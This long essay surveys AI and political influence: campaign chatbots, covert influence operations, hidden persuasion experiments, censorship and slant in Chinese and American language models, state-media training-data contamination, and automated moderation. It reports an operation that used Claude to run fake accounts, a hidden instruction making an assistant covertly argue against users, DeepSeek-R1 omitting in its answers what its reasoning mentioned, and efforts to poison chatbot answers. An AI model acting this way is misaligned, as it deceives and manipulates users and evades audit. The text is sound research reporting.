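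Political campaigns have used AI more openly. In 2026, a growing number had chatbots text with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, described himself as largely against AI but used a chatbot because he wanted voters to feel heard. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day. It works from campaign-approved material, records what each voter cares about, and sometimes tries to change the voter's mind.

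Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, adds that companies train some of these systems to sound like the candidate. The systems also collect data while they persuade, since a voter who explains her objections reveals them to the campaign. The number of conversations shows how many people a campaign can contact, but it is weak evidence of how many read past the first message or voted differently.

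Other campaigns try to influence chatbots they don't control. Operatives told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that they had made early and somewhat successful efforts to shape language models' answers. One method is to publish material designed for chatbots to find and repeat. This spreads influence over AI answers beyond the companies that build the models, which weakens the premise that few actors control it. But users are unlikely to recognise campaign material in a chatbot's answer. The risk may be greatest with hostile questions about a candidate, since chatbots in the October study generally turned to less trustworthy sources when asked to respond to opponents' criticisms.

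Covert influence operations use fake accounts to pass off a government's or client's message as the opinion of ordinary people. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 such accounts on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. OpenAI reported on several other operations that June, and Ben Nimmo, one of its investigators, told NPR that AI had not generally brought those operations more engagement.

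Both companies described operations they had caught, and they may have missed more skilful ones. The figures are also counts of interactions, which are little evidence of whether anybody changed their mind.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon points out that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. He expects both obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad.

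The eight-week experiment supports him on both points, since many people never saw the argument and those who did barely changed their views. His case is weaker for people who ask a chatbot for help. A voter who photographs her ballot and wants help choosing a county judge has already given the chatbot her attention, and she may have no view to overcome. The large shift on the psychedelics ballot measure, described earlier, fits this. Claude's users also wanted help deciding most often in low-profile contests. If chatbots have influenced any elections so far, those were more likely low-profile contests than presidential races, but the usage figures can't show whether an answer changed a vote.

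Small effects could also decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If a quarter of voters used one company's assistant, and it moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the favoured candidate would gain 0.25 points and the opponent would lose 0.25, changing the margin by half a point. Joe Biden won both Arizona and Georgia by less than that in 2020. The 1% comes from the basic income question, where the margin of error ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and the effect would probably be smaller for a presidential candidate.

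Deciding an election falls far short of entrenching an opinion. A side that wins by half a point can lose the next election by the same margin, and its opponents still make up almost half the electorate. An effect of this size would contribute to entrenchment mainly if the winner used the office to silence rivals.

The attention argument weakens as people use AI more, because those who consult an assistant about most things will give it more chances to persuade them. But more chances won't help much if brief remarks don't persuade, and longer arguments are easier to notice. A company could avoid this trade-off by changing the answers to questions that users ask anyway, for example by choosing which facts come first or which sources the model searches. The July test with social media came close to this and had a larger effect than the passing remarks about basic income, although the researchers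 had paid people to raise the subject.

Successful hidden influence might leave no public record, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Grok's remarks became news because they were absurd, so failed attempts are probably overrepresented among the known cases. Velez and colleagues reply that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what the chatbot writes, and that independent audits could find it. In their own records, it is visible to someone who can compare conversations. Participants whose assistant had the hidden instruction had an average of 1.21 conversations in which it argued against their view of basic income, compared with about 0.01 in the control group.

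An outside auditor doesn't have those records and must start new conversations. Questions about recipes or travel would have revealed almost nothing about the basic income instruction, so the auditor would have had to guess that it should ask about money and work. A company could also apply an instruction only to certain users, such as voters in one state, and an auditor with a new account elsewhere would see the ordinary assistant.

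## Political refusal and slant in language models

Political censorship is easier to test for than other omissions in a chatbot's answers, because the subjects a government suppresses are often well documented. Without such a record, auditors have to guess what is missing, and they often guess wrong. Researchers can ask many models about a list of banned topics and count how often each one refuses. Establishing why a model refused is much harder, and the reason affects who could undo the refusal.

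### Where control enters, and what a copy inherits

If a chatbot won't tell a student what happened in Beijing in June 1989, when Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, political control could have entered through the training data, post-training, or a filter on the running service.

Whether a restriction is in the model's weights or in a separate filter or system prompt matters when somebody copies the model. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, so a company in Brazil can download a model and run it on its own computers. The company gets whatever the model absorbed from its training data and post-training, but not the filter or system prompt, which stay on the developer's servers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a regulator could once compel only the firms in its own country, whereas a restriction in the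 weights is carried to other countries with the model.

The Brazilian company can retrain the inherited model to answer questions about 1989, and that may take little data if the model already has the facts. If the facts were missing from the training data, the company must first notice the gap, then find the facts and add them.

### China's rules for generative AI

The Chinese government mostly leaves censorship to companies, which monitor their own users and face fines or closure if they miss too much banned content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe how the government extended this system to chatbots. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms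 the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability.

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before releasing a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator reported that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. Companies must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it, so the rules apply at all three points where control is possible. During an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material.

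An engineer can't tell from a phrase such as "harming the nation's image" which questions to block. Companies have reason to refuse too much, since that only annoys some users, while permitting too much risks their licence to operate. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one reason a chatbot might refuse more than the government would have censored.

### Refusals, short answers and false ones

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events censored on social media. Most of the models answered every question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation.

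When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models generally gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. By this measure, about 8% to 22% of answers from the Chinese models were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% from the American ones, so the two best Chinese models were within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, whereas this answer could satisfy someone who had never heard of Liu.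 But it may have been an ordinary mistake by a model with little information about him.

Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than regulation. If the Chinese models refused because they were trained on censored Chinese text, they should have refused far less in English. They refused somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. If the Chinese models were just worse, they should also have done poorly on the 30 less sensitive questions, but the gap between Chinese and American models shrank on those. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules. That fits the regulatory explanation, but one model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM came from a university, which could also explain its lower refusal rate.

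Pan and Xu tested seven of the nine models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any product people use now. Pan and Xu also tested the models through interfaces for software developers, so they may have missed filters in the consumer apps. In manual tests, Ernie Bot sometimes shut down and erased a whole conversation.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) audits DeepSeek-R1 for censorship that a count of refusals would miss, by comparing the model's answers with the reasoning it writes out beforehand. Qiu et al. asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Only 12 requests produced an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the subject but the answer contained none of its keywords.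 These cases mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

The same thing never happened with 20 uncensored subjects, such as global warming, but 20 is too few for a strong comparison. Even if it also happened in 11% of answers on uncensored subjects, there would be about a 10% chance (0.89²⁰) of seeing no cases among 20. The keywords also came from the question, so their appearance in the reasoning shows that the model had identified the subject, but not that it had learned the censored facts.

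Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 would have given without suppression. V3's replies often contained words such as "transparency", "fact", "objective" and "improve" that were missing from R1's answers. The researchers take this as a sign that R1 avoids talk of accountability. But V3 may have responded to the reasoning by reviewing it, and a review would naturally contain words like "objective" and "improve". I would therefore put more weight on the 72 answers than on the missing words.

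### The same request in two countries

Neither audit shows whether a model avoids Chinese politics in particular or politics in general. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. The three versions of each request, 216 prompts in all, differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

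The researchers tested ten models, including recent ones from DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen and Kimi. When asked in English, these four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented country. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the request involved Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

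Comparing Chinese and American models provides much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues also made this comparison, using harmful political requests and equally harmful non-political ones. Relative to the American models, the Chinese models' refusal rate was 18 points higher for political requests than for non-political ones. But when the researchers divided the same eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, about a quarter of the divisions produced a difference at least that large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini eliminated the difference.

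The requests also varied in whether they asked only for help expressing an opinion or for help organising people, and in whether they supported or opposed the government. This variation tests how refusals depend on collective-action potential, meaning how far a message could help people organise, whatever its political direction. Earlier research on deleted social media posts found that Chinese censors cared more about collective-action potential than about criticism. The table shows how often the four Chinese models refused, averaged over all three settings.

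| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused most requests to organise people in favour of the government, which suggests they weren't only protecting it from criticism. On average, asking for help with organising raised refusals by 27 points, while opposing the government raised them by 15. Non-political organising raised them by only 8 points, so the models weren't just wary of group activities.

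The models were also stricter than the theory predicts. They refused 42% of the requests that opposed the government without organising anyone, even though tolerating such criticism helps a government find corrupt officials and failing policies. Three of the four models often refused these requests despite being able to distinguish them from requests that mobilise people. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, they correctly labelled 95% of the purely critical ones as not mobilising anybody.

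In Chinese, organising had almost the same effect as in English, but the gap between China and the foreign democracy was about 20 points, down from 62. Part of the reason is that the models deflected 23% of the political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap but doesn't fully restore it. An audit that counted only open refusals would have missed much of the restriction in the language that most users in China speak. AI reviewers classified the answers, and the researchers describe the Chinese results as preliminary.

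In the town with the car ban, this kind of restriction matters more than a biased opinion would. A resident who already opposes the ban might want a chatbot's help writing to 200 neighbours, but she doesn't need it to agree with her. If every available assistant declined, she could still spend an afternoon writing the letter herself. Refusals would be a greater obstacle in a society where people relied on AI for most of their writing.

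### State media in the training data

Developers outside China don't have to follow its censorship rules, but they train their models on text from the Chinese internet. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), argue that governments already influence American chatbots through training data, probably without meaning to. They ran six studies, five of them about China.

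The first study looked for government text in CulturaX, an open training set with about 189 million Chinese documents. It compared them with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents (1.64%) shared long strings of words with these articles, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would still leave most of the text in the training data.

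Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. Five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web.

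In the third study, researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model whose original training included little Chinese, and trained it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary web pages. They asked each version 144 questions about China. Almost 80% of the time, the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

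The retrained model changed most in Chinese, which suggested that commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain, could be tested by comparing their answers across languages. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and showed them in pairs to nine research assistants, who didn't know which was which. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time. With an AI model as the judge, the figures for questions about China were 69% for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

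The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. Models described the government more favourably in the national language than in English where the press was less free. In countries with a free press, their descriptions differed little between the two languages or were slightly more critical in the national language.

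Each of these results could be explained without state media. CulturaX may differ from the private training sets. A model can memorise a phrase without any change in the opinions it expresses. The Llama experiment shows that scripted news can cause a slant, but a small model that has just been trained on thousands of such articles is a poor proxy for a commercial one trained on them among billions of other pages. The difference between languages could come from ordinary Chinese writers, who may think better of their government than English-language writers do. Countries with a controlled press also differ from the rest in wealth, history and the amount of text online.

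The argument depends on the studies taken together. Patriotic writers could explain the gap between Chinese and English, but not why scripted news shifted Llama further than other news about the same events. I find the case for some influence convincing, but the size of that influence is unknown. A figure of 88% means that one answer was usually more favourable than the other, but it doesn't measure how much more favourable, and nobody measured whether readers' opinions changed.

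The commercial models in the paper are also old, although Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication. Developers could hide the gap between languages by secretly translating every question into English, but the state's text would remain in the training data.

### Writing for the machines

If state text can influence chatbots unintentionally, governments have a reason to produce text for that purpose. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text, repeat the same phrases, and write in a language with little other text online. State media are also usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some, like the *New York Times*, are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

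The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that some observers think the purpose was to contaminate AI training data and chatbot answers. The article count is slightly higher than the number of matching documents in CulturaX, which gathers many years of web pages. But developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training, so the number of articles published is a poor guide to how many a model learns from.

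A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page on the day it appears, but it stops when the page disappears or the search tool starts filtering it out. Text in the training data takes longer to reach users, but it stays in a model for as long as people use that model. If other websites keep copying the text, it can enter later models too, even after the government that wrote it has fallen. This is one of the few ways AI influence could outlast its makers without anyone maintaining it, though new training data could dilute it.

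### Models made outside China

American models also treat China as a special case. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the four American models refused none of the requests set in a foreign democracy but 23% of those set in China. They were also more likely to refuse requests for help with organising, though their pattern differed from that of the Chinese models. By the study's estimates, they refused about 8% of requests for help organising in support of a government and 22% of those for help organising against one.

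The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found something similar in a wider set of countries. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), researchers asked ten commercial models for material, such as protest flyers, criticising the governments and leaders of ten countries. Five of the countries (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia) punish such criticism, and the other five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Taiwan and Chile) do not. The Board's *An Export We Don't Want* gives an average refusal rate of 34% for the first group and 14% for the second. The models included DeepSeek, so these averages don't only reflect models made outside China.

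*AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that models differed widely in which leaders they would write flyers against. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against Xi but wrote all five against Turkey's president. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. With five attempts per leader, small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference between five flyers and none.

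The researchers sent every request from Australia, where all of this material is legal. *Chilling Political Dissent*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China and can't get help with their leaflets. Some models cited local laws against insulting the monarch. The models may not have had the user's location, so these refusals might have been meant to protect a user who could go to prison in Thailand. But the Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal, however confident, is not evidence of the real cause.

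Slant in domestic politics has attracted more attention in the United States. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and found that most answered left of centre. Models with only pre-training scored close to the middle, which would suggest that post-training causes the slant, but their answers were often too incoherent to confirm this. A questionnaire also measures what a model picks from a list, which may differ from what it writes when a user asks about a political issue such as rents.

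In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gave companies a financial reason to change their models, and because a developer usually sells much the same model to everyone, those changes can also reach the public. The order is still far weaker than the Chinese rules, because an American company can give up the government's business and keep its other customers, while a company in China can't release a chatbot to the public without the regulator's assessment.

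Companies have responded with their own neutrality tests. Anthropic's test gives Claude pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it helps both equally well. Anthropic reports a 94% score for even-handedness, according to Osmonbekov. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

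Both companies designed their own tests, chose the questions and used their own models to grade the answers. The tests mainly measure balance between the American left and right, so a chatbot could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still refuse every request for a flyer about Xi Jinping. Balance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because on some questions one side has the facts wrong.

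### Telling censorship from caution

A model that refuses to write a post about Tiananmen Square may be censoring the subject, or it may refuse to write political posts of any kind. InfoOps Bench, by Quelle and colleagues, measures how often models will turn claims spread by Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets into social media posts. A low rate could reflect a refusal to spread propaganda or a general refusal to write about politics, so the researchers also tested 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland joining NATO, and 50 well-documented statements critical of China. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post without weakening the claim.

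| Model | Claims from state operations | Harmless political facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored best against state propaganda, but partly because it was cautious about all political posts, often adding advice on journalism ethics to harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote almost every harmless post but balked at posts criticizing China, which looks like censorship. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, treated harmless posts and criticism of China almost the same way. Chinese origin therefore doesn't determine how a model behaves, at least in English.

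The harmless facts did not criticize anyone, so the comparison cannot show whether a model treats criticism of China differently from criticism of other governments. A model that tends to avoid accusing any government of atrocities would also do worse on the China statements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 18-point drop may be an example. Testing fifty documented criticisms of other governments would have settled this. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the place.

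InfoOps Bench offers a rare view of a filter at work. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer. Kimi complied with about 48 of the 200. Even if it had complied with all 55 blocked prompts, its rate would have been only about 52%, far below its 88% on harmless facts. Something other than the filter, most likely in the model's weights, must account for the rest of the gap.

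Researchers have found what may be part of that mechanism in other Chinese models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the inner workings of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B. When a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers. A crosscoder learns to rebuild these lists for two models at once, using a common set of patterns called features. One feature might become active whenever the text is about cooking. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the features for each model alone, so the crosscoder could pick up patterns that one model had and the other lacked.

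One feature that only Qwen had was related to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers tested it by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when the feature was strengthened and a more truthful answer when the feature was weakened. Steering Llama in the same way had almost no effect. Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

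The party feature appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder, and the American feature appeared in four. The researchers also found a party feature in a small DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it is not an independent case. They looked for political features because earlier work suggested they would exist. Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers make no claim about whether deliberate training or the data produced the political features they describe.

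Steering shows that Qwen refused despite having learned something about the killings, since a change to its internal activity was enough to bring that information out. Anyone with the skill can make the same change after downloading the weights, but not when using the model through a company's website or app.

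## Automated removal and ranking of online speech

Even complete control over chatbots would not extend to most of what people say to one another online. The companies that run social media, forums and messaging apps decide which posts to remove and which to show first. With millions of posts a day, they have to use software, and the methods for finding spam are much the same as those for finding news of a protest.

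### How software screens a post

Suppose a resident of the town with the car ban posts a photograph of closed shops on a large platform, with a few lines blaming the ban. A typical system runs the cheapest check first:

1. The software looks for known items. It turns the photograph into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of banned pictures. It also checks the text against a list of banned words.
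2. A classifier, which is a model trained on posts that people have labelled as allowed or banned, estimates the probability that the post breaks the rules.
3. A language model reads the post together with the platform's written policy and names the rule that the post breaks, if any.
4. The platform removes the post, demotes it so that few people see it, sends it to a human reviewer, or leaves it alone.

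Matching works only on things somebody has already banned. In an interview by Chen, *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), the political scientist Margaret Roberts gives the example of a picture sent on WeChat, China's main messaging app, which may never arrive if its hash is in a database of forbidden images. A classifier can also catch posts that nobody has seen before, but it gives only a probability, so the company has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts.

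*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a moderation system that the Chinese search company Baidu sells to other firms. The system blocks a post, slows its spread or queues it for human review, depending on the estimated probability that it breaks the rules. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the models. Users who repeatedly break the rules build up a risk score and face stronger penalties.

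### What language models change

A person who reads a post every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so a platform with 10 million posts a day would need about 3,500 people to read them all. Ryan and colleagues looked at 100 job advertisements for Chinese content reviewers in 2025 and found that the most common salary was ¥3,000 to ¥6,000 a month (about $420 to $840). At the midpoint of that range and 22 shifts a month, reading one post costs about one US cent. A small language model can do it for much less. Because classifiers were already cheap, most of the saving is on posts they handled badly and people had to read.

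Many of the posts that censors look for are written in code. Chinese internet users write "river crab" to mock the official policy of a "harmonious society", because "river crab" sounds like "harmonious" in Chinese. A banned-word list must include "river crab" to catch these posts, but then it also catches recipes. A language model can use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. But *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a paper on disguised offensive language in Chinese, cites research in which language models did well on explicit violations but still needed human help with implied meanings. Detection is also difficult because people keep inventing new codes.

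Language models also let companies change their rules faster. To train a classifier on a new rule, a company has to collect examples, label them and retrain the model. With a language model, an employee can rewrite a paragraph of the policy, and the new version applies to the next post. The company can also apply the new policy to everything people posted last year.

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that China's mostly human censors removed the great majority of posts they objected to within 24 hours. The paper describes this as a remarkable feat of organisation, because each decision had to reach tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Censors using a language model would need to share their written policy with hardly anyone.

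### Why most removals can be mistakes

Even when moderation software is accurate, most of its removals can be mistakes. Suppose a platform has 10 million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule, and its software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the platform removes every flagged post, it takes down 9,500 posts that break the rule and 99,900 that don't.

| | Posts | Removed |
|---|---|---|
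| Targeted posts | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Other posts | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,400 |

Only 9,500 of the 109,400 removals, about 9%, are correct. The software classifies 99% of all posts correctly, but there are 999 innocent posts for every targeted one, so wrongly removing 1% of the innocent posts accounts for most of the removals. Reducing that rate to 0.1% would raise the share of correct removals to about 49%.

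The original 1% error rate would be a serious problem for a platform that wants lawful speech. Someone who makes 100 innocent posts has a 63% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and people who lose posts for no reason may leave. The platform could have people check everything the software flags before removing it. At ten seconds a post, that would take 38 reviewers instead of 3,500, but they would have little time to consider each post.

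A censor may delete every flagged post. The system removes about 10.5 innocent posts for every targeted one (99,900 ÷ 9,500), so this makes sense if missing a targeted post does more than 10.5 times as much damage as deleting an innocent one. An official who might lose his job over one call to protest would probably accept many more innocent deletions for each targeted one. But when a government deletes too much, people who expect to lose their posts stop writing the complaints it would like to read.

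### What Chinese censors deleted

King and colleagues tested whether Chinese censors delete criticism of the government, as researchers had long assumed, or mainly try to stop people acting together. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese sites, usually before the censors reached them, and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared.

Censors removed about 13% of the posts overall. The researchers had sorted 85 topics by political sensitivity in advance, but sensitivity mattered less than expected. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive. The subject of a sudden burst of posts mattered much more. When a burst concerned a protest or something else that might bring people together, the share of deleted posts was 27 percentage points higher than at other times on the same topic. The share didn't rise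 during bursts about government policy or other news.

Censors deleted posts about such events whether they supported or opposed the government. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, they heavily censored a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it sent crowds out to buy salt. Censors also deleted pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which were exceptions to the theory because neither involved protest.

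The 2011 data left out posts that automatic filters had stopped before publication. *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) reports an experiment designed to include such posts. Between April and July 2013, the researchers submitted 1,200 original posts to 100 Chinese sites and tracked what happened to each. The same writers produced posts for and against the government, about protests and about other news, and the researchers randomly assigned the posts to accounts.

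Posts about four events with collective-action potential, such as a village protest over land taken for a golf course, were about 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored than posts about other events. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no detectable difference to its chance of being censored, even when it named a leader.

The researchers also set up their own social media site inside China, which only they could use, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

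Automatic filters performed badly in the experiment. They held back 40% of the posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared, about a quarter of all the posts the researchers submitted. The filters were only slightly more likely to hold posts about collective action, and they held slightly more posts that supported the government than opposed it. They relied on keywords, and a post praising an anti-corruption policy uses many of the same words as one attacking it, so human censors had to correct the filters' choices afterwards.

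Government-run sites held back more posts than private ones, which is consistent with their different incentives. A government employee who let a protest post through could be fired immediately, while private sites wanted to publish as much as possible to attract users.

These studies are strong evidence about 2011 and 2013, but the experiment covered only four collective-action events, and what censors tolerate can change. According to ChinaFile's *Weibo Whack-a-Mole*, when China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, censors erased pictures of Winnie the Pooh, whom Xi Jinping is said to resemble. The pictures did not call for protest. Fang found that criticism of the leader's personal hold on power was 42.5% more likely to be censored than criticism of public services, though this finding comes from a student thesis and is weaker evidence than the experiment.

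### Censorship as an added cost

Most Chinese censorship is easy to get around. People can reach blocked sites through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the site they are visiting, and censors rarely delete every post on a subject. Roberts, who worked on both studies of deleted posts, argues in *Censored* (2018) that such censorship still works because it acts as a tax on information, and most people won't make even a small extra effort to read about politics.

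She distinguishes three methods. Fear deters people who know what is forbidden and what the punishment is. Friction makes information slower or harder to find, for example by moving it down the search results. Flooding buries information under other posts. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview by Farrell, she says that people dislike being censored, and that an obvious ban can draw attention to whatever the government is hiding. Friction is harder to notice, because a page may be slow for reasons unrelated to censorship.

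A sudden ban can increase access to forbidden material. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied what happened when China blocked Instagram. Many users got a VPN to keep using it, which also gave them access to sites such as Twitter and Wikipedia. Censorship that works by making information harder to reach also fails in a crisis, when people believe their safety depends on finding something out.

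Friction would therefore entrench beliefs mainly on subjects people care little about. In the town example, friction corresponds to hiding some of the critics. Ranking software can hide posts without deleting them, and language models can write the posts used in flooding. The effect of friction on opinion is less clear. Roberts told Chen that her book measures access to information and that she couldn't say much about the effect on what people think or do.

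### Language models in the Chinese system

In March 2025, journalists and researchers described a dataset left on an unsecured server. It held 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive posts. According to TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, the examples included a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police extorting entrepreneurs. AI News' *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship* also mentions labour disputes, pollution and satire about current leaders.

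This list covers much more than collective action, but a flagged post isn't necessarily deleted. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) quotes the prompt in the dataset, an instruction to sort each post into a category for use in "public opinion monitoring services". A government that tolerates complaints about corrupt police to learn from them would also want software to find those complaints. The dataset doesn't show how accurate the model was or how many of the flagged posts were deleted.

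Ryan and colleagues describe a market for these tools. Chinese law requires companies to screen users' posts, which is expensive for small companies. Tencent and Baidu sell them the same screening software they use themselves. Tencent's system can monitor workplace chats as well as public posts. Much of this description comes from the sellers' own marketing, and they have reason to exaggerate what their software can do.

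The job advertisements are better evidence of what the software can't do. Employers still wanted reviewers with "political acumen" and a sense of which stories might become sensitive. They also expected reviewers to report new slang and the system's mistakes so that engineers could improve it, so the reviewers were helping to automate their own jobs. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise reports that AI does the first scan and people decide ambiguous cases.

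According to Ryan and colleagues, another gap is that commercial Chinese models work poorly in Uyghur and Tibetan, which have too few speakers for companies to profit from serving them. The Chinese state has responded by funding a laboratory in Beijing that develops models for these languages and uses them to analyse public opinion.

Chinese rules cover ranking as well as removal. Since March 2022, they have required platforms' recommendation algorithms to "actively spread positive energy", which usually means praise for party policies and national achievements. Demoting critics and promoting praise can make the official view look more popular than it is, which may discourage dissent even if it persuades nobody.

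### Does turning the ranking off undo its effect?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested how ranking affects political opinion by replacing the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users saw a different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Many people took this as evidence that ranking has little political effect.

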